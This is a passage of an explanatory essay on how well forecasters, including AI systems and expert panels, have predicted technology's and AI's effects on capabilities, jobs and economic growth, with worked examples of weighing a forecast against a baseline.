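The same arithmetic applies to any social change that could happen in any year, such as a ban on a product. But splitting the future into many detailed stories can make forecasts worse. In an exercise for Tetlock's 2005 book, experts imagined different ways a country's future might go and gave each a probability. The probabilities often added up to well over 100%. The foxes, who could imagine more ways for things to happen, made this mistake more than the hedgehogs.

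Tetlock's models and the Forecasting Collaborative's both showed that it is hard to beat a forecast that extends the existing trend, but a new technology's effects seldom have a trend to extend yet.

### AI systems and a million questions

AI systems can now apply all these methods quickly and cheaply, but in mid-2025 they still trailed expert forecasters. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The best models seemed to score better than the crowd but did significantly worse than the experts.

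AI systems caught up with superforecasters within about a year. Karger, Bastani and colleagues had built ForecastBench, a test that asks AI systems about events that haven't happened yet, so that no system can have read the answer. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. According to Harford, superforecasters score 68.9 on the test's index, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Always saying 50% earns 50, and a perfect forecaster would earn 100. Brier scores, where lower is better, are about 0.10 for superforecasters and the best AI systems and about 0.14 for ordinary people.

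The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, so comparing them with AI systems in 2026 relies on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set of questions was. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raised further objections in *Not So Fast*. The test's questions from prediction platforms supposedly need human judgment, but they include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company also suspects that AI systems may be copying market prices, because one model's forecasts matched them almost exactly. Good Judgment would lose business if AI forecasts were as good as its own, but its complaints about the questions are reasonable.

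Metaculus's test avoids the first problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. A team of the ten best AI systems trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by 20.03 points per question in spring 2025, 1.25 a year later and 0.26 in summer 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points more than 90% of the time. According to Wilson, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

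Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) why he changed his mind. He had thought good forecasting needed judgment that comes from living in the world, but he now thinks people often use judgment because proper research would take them too long. In half an hour, an AI system can do analysis that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking how often similar events have happened.

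Markets and forecasting websites, where people put money or reputation behind their forecasts, also have a good record. On a prediction market, a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens and costs 70 cents implies a 70% chance. A study by Dickerson, Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University, published in PNAS in October 2026 and first posted as *The knowability of the future*, examined about a million such forecasts on four platforms, covering twelve subjects and horizons from hours to years. Events given a 30% chance, for example, happened about 30% of the time, and forecasts were already this accurate a quarter of the way through a contract's life.

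Decker (2026) points out in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that a perfectly calibrated market can be as useless as Prieto's stock forecaster. Calibration alone therefore doesn't justify the economist Tabarrok's (2026) comment in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, "Can't beat that."

The platforms' errors also varied by subject. They overestimated the chances of events to do with technology, war and international relations, and underestimated those to do with elections, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru. The error on technology matters most here, and it is in the same direction as that of the 1990s optimists, who tended to expect adoption too early. Current markets also have few questions about society. *ForecastGym* (2026), a test of AI forecasters, screened 6,754 questions from two large markets, and sport accounted for 95.5% of those from Polymarket and 92.2% of those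 from Kalshi.

### From short questions to social effects

Most of these successes concern events a few days to a year away. Muehlhauser notes that most questions in the Good Judgment Project had horizons of one to six months. He adds in a discussion of his review that superforecasters' accuracy fell only slowly as the horizon lengthened, and that this pattern is at least compatible with a slow decline over longer periods. But a twenty-year forecast would extend the pattern to a horizon forty times longer than six months, and Tetlock's long-range evidence covers only two subjects that rarely change.

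Skill in forecasting also comes partly from practice. A person or an AI system that forecasts hundreds of short-term questions a year soon learns whether the events it rates 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Someone who forecasts twenty years ahead may get that kind of feedback only once in a career. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, an essay on a long-range forecasting tournament, says the entries read more like opinion polls than predictions.

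A forecast of a technology's effects is also a claim about causes. If AI raises unemployment, then unemployment is higher than it would have been without AI. Forecasters in tournaments mostly predict what will happen, which they can get right without knowing why. Predicting how a ban on some technology would change the chance of a recession requires comparing two futures, only one of which will happen. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) lists such conditional questions among the unsolved problems for AI forecasters and says we don't yet know how much of their success extends to these questions.

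Skilled forecasters could still have improved on parts of the Declaration. In February 1996, the organizers of a forecasting tournament could have asked whether American courts would strike down the indecency rules by the end of 1997, and a good forecaster would have begun with how courts had treated earlier limits on speech. The organizers could even have asked whether China would be filtering foreign websites in 2026. They would probably not have asked whether a few private companies would decide what billions of people may say online, because hardly anyone in 1996 had thought of it.

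## How have forecasts about AI fared so far?

Forecasters have been more careful about AI than Barlow was about the internet. Since 2022 several groups have given probabilities and dates for dozens of questions about it, and some of those dates have passed. Most groups expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did, sometimes decades later. Their forecasts of adoption were more accurate. Few forecasts of AI's effects on society can be checked yet, and in the boldest of those, forecasters expected change too soon or in the wrong occupations.

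### The Persuasion Tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest about threats to humanity. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

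The table shows the probability each group had given to four AI results that later happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three are scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
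| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% receive Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would receive. As with Barlow's predictions, the four errors probably have a common cause, since anyone who expected slow progress in AI would have been wrong on all four.

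The same people underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

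Across all 38 questions, the gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough that it could be due to chance. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

But the typical participant failed to beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". These baselines did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. "No change" must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat "no change", but it did not beat "the trend continues".

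The Institute also found that people's accuracy on the short-term questions had close to zero correlation with their views about the long-term risks. So we can't yet use people's records on benchmark scores and hydrogen prices to decide whose view of AI's long-term effects to trust. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including one on the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work.

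### A monthly panel of experts

In June 2025 the same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, who are computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Each monthly survey has five or six questions, and an expert who answers them all year earns $2,000. For events, panellists give a probability. For quantities, they usually give a middle estimate, a low value and a high value, and they think there is a one-in-four chance that the result will be below the low value and the same chance that it will be above the high one. The "median expert" is the one whose estimate falls in the middle when the experts' estimates are ranked.

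The organisers write the rule for settling each question in advance, which avoids most of the problems that Muehlhauser found in old forecasts. This works best for questions about capability. For example, they can settle a question about a benchmark score by checking the leaderboard. One question about society is how large AI's overall impact will be by 2040, on a scale that runs from a new brand of windscreen wiper to the rise of humans. The organisers say they will never settle it because it is "inherently subjective". They will settle another, on how fast AI has progressed by 2030, by asking the panel. They also left a question about the hours pupils spend with AI tutors out of their analysis because so many panellists misread it.

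The panel's capability forecasts have already done badly. In its second survey, in 2025, it asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, six of them then unsolved, and each carries a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 3% or less for 2027. The doubters pointed out that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this kind of creative work at all.

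OpenAI published a solution to one of the six, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's AI model, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

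The panel's question may take longer to settle. It resolves when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, credibly reports a solution. If people solved the problem with AI's help, at least three of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original and probably indispensable. The Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but defends an unhurried evaluation. If the Institute withheld its report until 2028, the question could resolve "no" for 2027, and the people who gave 3% would get an excellent score even though the event had happened. Some of them had counted on such a delay, because the rules require at least two years between publication and a prize.

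Other groups did no better on mathematics. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, scores the main groups of forecasters, including himself, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd himself gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

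The panel also underestimated AI's progress on two benchmarks. FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to solve 75% of them by the end of 2030, but it had solved 94% by September 2026. The other benchmark is a set of 15 very hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model solved five of the problems, or 33%, soon after the survey closed. Each correct answer adds almost seven points to the score, but the model still reached 33% about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

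### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can finish, based on how long skilled people take. The tasks are mostly in software. A system's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Its 50% horizon is always longer, because a system that usually completes two-hour tasks may still complete much longer ones half the time.

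When LEAP opened its survey about the 80% horizon on 20 April 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was close to the other two. Todd had forecast about six hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought this was on track.

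METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the best public models have a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours. We can't compare this with the panel's 3.4 hours, because it is a 50% horizon and comes from a new and harder set of tasks. The update also estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings above the May 2026 figure of 3.4 hours. Unless the 80% horizon grows far more slowly than the 50% horizon, all three groups' forecasts will have been too late, with the superforecasters' the closest.

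### Todd's ranking, and the trouble with scoring early

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public most underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. He suggests that readers would have done well to expect what these executives promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

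He gives two reasons for his own errors, which probably apply to others. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in ratios. If a benchmark score is doubling at a steady rate, it takes as long to rise from 10% to 20% as from 2% to 4%, so a forecaster who sees 10% and expects 12% next will be far too low.

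A small error in the estimated growth rate becomes a large error in the forecast over time. Suppose forecasters think some measure of AI doubles every seven months, but it doubles every four. After one year, it has grown eightfold when they expected a little over threefold, so their forecast is too low by a factor of about 2.4. After three years, it is too low by a factor of more than 14.

Forecasts made a year ahead have done better. In a survey that asked people to predict AI's benchmark scores for the end of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. Both forecasts were slightly or moderately low but close enough to be useful. The worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking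 skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

Todd's ranking probably exaggerates how far people underestimated AI, because he scored many forecasts before their deadlines. He can count a benchmark forecast for the end of 2026 as too low once AI passes the predicted score, but he can't count one as too high until the year is over. Todd's own forecast that AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, and it isn't yet among his misses. The finding that others were too cautious also supports his March 2025 argument that AI might match human abilities by 2030. But the Persuasion Tournament's benchmark results also suggest that people underestimated AI, as does the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came decades before the researchers' median date.

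His praise for company leaders seems at odds with the results in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the "loudest" public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven forecasts and marked one correct. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The correct forecast came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who does not run an AI company and predicted that AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025.

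Five forecasts chosen for the attention they drew are weak evidence about leaders in general, and the site checks its verdicts by asking two AI models whether they agree. Much of the difference between the Ledger's results and Todd's also comes from the scoring rules. The Ledger's scores depend on whether something happened by the stated date, while Todd measures how late it was. For much the same reason, studies of older technologies found hit rates as different as 14% and 76%.

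Many predictions about AI and society could not satisfy either rule. *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post that collects them, includes a warning from Anthony Aguirre that humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines. No event in 2027 could show whether he was right. The post also includes a prediction from the journalist Kevin Roose that one or more companies will soon claim to have built an AI that can do almost any mental task a person can, probably in 2026 or 2027. Anyone can check this prediction, because it is about what companies will say.

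### Code, work hours and revenue

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but he did not say whose code. The AI Forecast Ledger lists the prediction as missed. Later that year a LEAP panellist, who took it to mean code written in the United States, called it "a fantastic dud".

According to the news site Infobae, Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. If Amodei meant his own company, his forecast took 18 months to come true, which is about a year late and at the outer limit of Todd's rule. If he meant all programmers, Anthropic is a poor guide, because it makes the tool, its engineers know it especially well, and no customer or regulator has to approve its internal use.

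Either way, it was an adoption forecast, and the share of code that AI writes doesn't determine what happens to programmers' jobs or how much faster the work gets done. If an engineer spends a fifth of the day typing and the rest deciding what to build, AI that does all the typing saves at most a fifth of the day, unless it also helps with the deciding. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had unusual access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

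LEAP's forecast of AI use at work looks at first like another underestimate. In 2025 the median expert expected generative AI to assist 4% of American work hours by the end of that year, 8% by the end of 2027 and 18% by the end of 2030. The forecast is judged against a national survey, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in which workers report their own use. Todd gives the survey's 2025 result as 5.7%.

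However, the organisers had told panellists that the figure for September 2024 was 2%. The economists behind the survey later revised their work, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1% for November 2024. The experts had expected the share of hours to double in about 15 months, but it rose by about 40% in roughly a year. If they had started from 4.1% and still expected it to double, they would have forecast about 8%, which would have been too high. The revised estimate for 2024 ranges from 1.6% to 6.6%, which includes both the forecast and the result. So this forecast was too low mostly because of a bad baseline, and the experts, if anything, overestimated how fast adoption would grow.

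Forecasts of revenue, a better-measured sign of adoption, were too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about an unusually fast takeover of work by AI, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was then earning around $65 billion. Todd reports that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period.

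### Radiologists

The best-known failed forecast about AI and jobs comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

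Hospitals did not stop training radiologists, and their number in the United States grew 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute figures cited in the AI Forecast Ledger. The profession reported a shortage in 2025. The institute projects that the supply will grow by a further 26% between 2023 and 2055 and that the shortage will last. The rise in headcount is evidence against Hinton's forecast, but the projection is not, because it is also a long-range forecast.

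Hinton forecast what AI would be able to do and based his advice on that forecast. By 2021 AI systems could match radiologists at finding certain conditions on certain kinds of scan, so the forecast was partly right. The advice also depended on other changes. AI would have to read the whole range of scans, hospitals and regulators would have to trust it without a doctor's signature, and the rest of the job, such as advising surgeons and performing procedures, would have to shrink or pass to someone else. Demand for scans would also have to stay level, but hospitals that can read scans faster may order more of them. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

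The ten years he allowed have now passed as well. Even if AI eventually reduces the number of radiologists, a student who took his advice in 2016 will have given up at least a decade of well-paid work in a field short of staff.

### The 47% figure

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation. The estimate covered jobs that computers could take over in "perhaps a decade or two", judged by technical capability alone. Frey and Osborne explicitly declined to estimate how many jobs would actually go, but newspapers often reported the figure as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear.

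A group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations, given enough data. Frey and Osborne then described every occupation by nine features, such as how much it depends on originality, persuasion or finger dexterity. An algorithm learned which features went with the researchers' judgments and used them to estimate the probability that computers could do each of 702 occupations. Those above 70% counted as "high risk".

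American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and about 159 million in 2025. This refutes the newspapers' version of Frey and Osborne's forecast, or at least shows that other jobs more than replaced any that disappeared. It doesn't test what Frey and Osborne wrote, because a job can be technically easy to automate and still exist. In 2016 economists working for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, objected that machines take over tasks but seldom whole occupations. After allowing for differences in the work done by people with the same job title, they estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk.

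The ranking of occupations is easier to check than the total, and it erred in both directions. Frey and Osborne gave software developers about a 4% probability of automation and mathematicians about 5%, because they thought originality would be a lasting obstacle for computers. AI has since made some of its fastest progress on the central skills of both jobs. Frey and Osborne rated taxi drivers at 89%, but most taxis still have a driver. The researchers whose judgments trained the algorithm based them on the machines of 2013, which were good at routine work with clear rules, so the forecast mostly reflected what computers could already do easily. The next decade's progress came from systems that learned from huge quantities of text and code.

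### Entry-level jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. That window runs to May 2030, so the forecast can't be judged wrong yet, but it hasn't come true early either. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI had not yet had large effects on employment or economic output. Most forecasters had expected this, including Todd, who had written that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while". The most successful forecast of AI's effects so far is therefore "no large change yet", which is like forecasting "no tornado".

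Small effects on young workers are harder to rule out. Murphy and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 that found little effect on overall employment, but also one that found a marked decline for beginners. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen based that study on records from ADP, which handles payroll for millions of American workers. After adjusting for shocks that hit whole firms, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones between late 2022 and mid-2025. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. One would expect this pattern if AI had begun to replace beginners, whose knowledge comes mostly from textbooks, before experienced workers.

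The timing is some evidence against that reading. The decline began around the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out and few companies were using it for serious work. Interest rates had also risen sharply that year, and technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Hiring cuts first affect people who don't yet have a job, so a slump in technology could produce a similar pattern without AI. If the gap kept widening after the slump ended, AI would become the likelier cause. The 13% is also a relative decline for one age group in certain jobs, far smaller than the loss Amodei described.

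The LEAP panel's forecasts about entry-level hiring are closer to the current numbers. At the 15 largest technology companies, people with a year's experience or less made up 7% of new hires when the panel answered in late 2025, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected the share to stay near 7% through 2040, and the superforecasters expected it to recover to 10%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Some panellists blamed AI for the low figure and others blamed the wider economy. Either group could forecast the percentage correctly, so an accurate forecast wouldn't show which explanation is right.

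The panel's forecast for office work as a whole has the same limitation. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The forecast has a clear date and baseline, but the organisers did not ask how much of the slowdown AI would cause. Growth of 2% would therefore be consistent with either AI displacing office workers or a recession.

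## How much weight should a forecast of AI's impact get?

Most of the bolder forecasts about AI and society can't be checked yet because their dates haven't arrived. A government planning unemployment insurance or a student choosing a profession has to act anyway. They can at least work out how much a forecast should change their expectations.

### Splitting the claim

Almost any outcome could fit the forecast that "AI will transform the economy". To judge it, a reader first has to turn it into a claim that events could refute, such as that American output will grow by an average of 10% a year from 2028 to 2032. That claim has four parts. AI must be able to do most office work as cheaply and reliably as people (capability). Firms must hand the work over to it (adoption). Regulators, unions, customers and rival firms must not block or undo the change (response). Output must then rise by that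 much, without being held back by work that AI can't do, such as building power stations (effect).

A forecaster's record often differs between technical and social questions. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 described what AI would look like in 2026 and later helped to write *AI 2027*. He correctly predicted that chatbots would come first, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run of 2024. His political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. Nardo argues that the people best known for forecasting AI earned their reputations on technical questions, and that politics, the economy and culture will matter more from now on. A good record on benchmarks therefore justifies giving weight to someone's forecasts of capability, but not much weight to their forecasts of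 politics, the economy or culture.

When several people have forecast the same thing, the average or median is the place to start. Finally, weighing a forecast requires a baseline from a source other than the forecast itself.

### Weighing a forecast against a baseline

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that economic growth is normally about 2% a year with a standard deviation of 1 point, so that it falls between 1% and 3% about two-thirds of the time. A forecaster says AI will raise it to 10%, and forecasts of this kind typically miss by 4 points. If both errors follow a bell curve, the best estimate weights each number by one over its squared error:

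Weight on the forecast = (1/4²) / (1/1² + 1/4²) = 1/(1 + 16) ≈ 6%

Estimate = 2% + 0.06 × (10% − 2%) ≈ 2.5%

A forecast 8 points above the baseline has moved the estimate by half a point. Under this baseline, growth of 10% is eight standard deviations from normal, so a transformed economy is practically impossible before any forecast is considered. As a result, no forecaster with a typical error of 4 points could change the estimate much.

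Now suppose the baseline includes a 10% chance that the economy is about to change in kind, with growth then averaging 10% and a standard deviation of 4. The question is how likely the forecaster would be to say "10%" in each case. In an ordinary economy, the forecast would have to be 8 points too high, when the typical gap is √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1. In a transformed economy, 10% is exactly what one would expect to hear. The bell curves make the forecast about 4.8 times as likely in the transformed economy, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 4.8:9, and the chance of transformation rises from 10% to about 35%. The new estimate is

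0.35 × 10% + 0.65 × 2.5% ≈ 5.1%

| Chance of a transformed economy before the forecast | Chance after it | Estimate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 5% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 35% | 5.1% |
| 30% | 67% | 7.5% |

The forecast and the forecaster's record are the same in every row. Two people who agree about both can still end up 5 points apart if they disagree about the baseline.

The forecaster's record still matters. If the forecaster sells AI and would forecast 10% growth whatever the truth, the forecast carries no information and the chance of transformation stays where it was. With a typical error of 2 percentage points instead of 4, the same forecast would raise a 10% chance of transformation to about 97%, but nobody has shown that kind of accuracy about growth under a new technology.

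The 5.1% is also an odd estimate because it averages two very different futures. In the third row, growth has only about a 6% chance of falling between 4% and 6%.

### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast AI's capabilities and its economic effects separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the experts they invited finished the survey, which took eight hours on average.

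The survey described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the economy overall and within each scenario.

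The economists gave slow progress an average probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The superforecasters were a little more doubtful, giving 45.0% to slow and 12.6% to rapid, while the public gave rapid progress 18.1%. The next table shows each group's median forecasts for around 2050. Growth is the yearly average for 2045–2049, and the 80% interval runs from the typical low estimate to the typical high estimate. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, now about 62%.

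| Group | Growth, overall | Growth if progress is rapid | 80% interval if rapid | Participation if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 57.7% |

Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the economists' predicted fall in participation to AI, or about 10 million jobs, and the rest mostly to an ageing population. The economists were quite unsure how far participation would fall. Their 80% interval for 2050 under rapid progress runs from 45.5% to 61%, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study for general readers. At the low end, most American adults would be outside the labour force. The interval is wide even for 2030, from 54.7% to 62.3%,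 according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, which draws on the study's tables.

The economists saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress but expected economic growth of 2.5% a year to 2030, barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years. Their median forecast for the same period was 3.3% even if AI surpassed people at most tasks. The United States last averaged more than 3.5% over a decade in 1992–2001. No group's median came near the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

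Whether 2.5% counts as "little change" depends on the baseline. Official and private forecasters typically expect growth of about 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. After 25 years, an economy growing by 2.5% a year would be about 22% larger than one growing by 1.7%. The economists therefore expect something, presumably in large part AI, to offset a slowdown that most other forecasters expect.

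### A lesson from history or an error?

The economists' most common explanation for modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing, falling immigration, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres.

Misjudging AI's capabilities would hardly change their growth forecast. Their median forecasts for growth to 2030 were 2.0% under slow AI progress, 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. Weighting these by the scenario probabilities gives about 2.5%, which matches their overall forecast. Even if they misjudged AI as badly as forecasters misjudged its progress in mathematics, certainty of rapid progress would raise their forecast only to 3.3%, an increase of less than a percentage point.

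Karger and colleagues also broke down the spread in the growth forecasts. About 79% came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, 16% from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to growth, and 0.3% from disagreement about how capable AI would become. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people disagree about AI rather than economics. The breakdown may understate disagreement about AI, because the rapid scenario has no upper limit. Two economists who both gave it a 20% chance may have pictured very different machines, and the method would count that as a disagreement about economics.

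The adoption part of the forecast looks low. The economists expected AI to assist 10.1% of American work hours in 2030, or 24.2% under rapid progress. The share was already 5.7% in late 2025, up from 4.1% a year earlier. If it kept rising by 1.6 points a year, it would pass 12% by the end of 2029. These figures are uncertain, but experts who forecast slower growth than this should explain why they expect it.

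The slow-adoption argument also fits the forecast for 2030 better than the one for 2050. The productivity boom of the late 1990s came about 25 years after the microprocessor. If AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, a similar delay would bring the gains some time around the 2050s, and growth should by then be rising quickly. Yet the economists' growth forecast under rapid progress rises only from 3.3% for 2030 to 3.5% for 2050. Delay alone can't explain why the two numbers are so close, though a boost could come and go between those dates, as the computer boom did after 2004, and an ageing population could hide part of it.

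Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that respondents may have stayed too close to the past data displayed prominently beside each survey question. LEAP's panellists, who answered similar questions in February 2026, gave rapid progress a higher probability but made almost the same economic forecasts. They may have thought hard about bottlenecks, or they may have based their growth forecasts on the chart of past data.

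*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a research institute at Anthropic, shows what would have to happen for growth to be much faster. In its model, AI takes over or assists with a growing share of the tasks in office and professional jobs. The work AI can't do limits the gains because tasks complement each other. Cheaper contract review, for example, doesn't remove the need for a court hearing. Growth depends mainly on how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it saves on each task, and whether it replaces workers or helps them.

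| Scenario for 2030 | Output compared with no AI | Consequences for workers |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment up by a tenth of a point |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Employment in office and professional jobs down about 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Nearly one in five office and professional workers unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's mental work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues imagined AI that could do most mental work, but they forecast growth of 3.3% a year. The two figures differ largely because they assume firms use different amounts of that ability.

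Korinek and colleagues give their scenarios no probabilities. They point out that the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the muted employment data of recent years fit both the modest scenario and the beginning of the extreme one. In terms of the worked example, evidence that is equally likely in both worlds doesn't change the odds, so people who cite today's calm job market against the extreme scenario are mostly restating their baseline.

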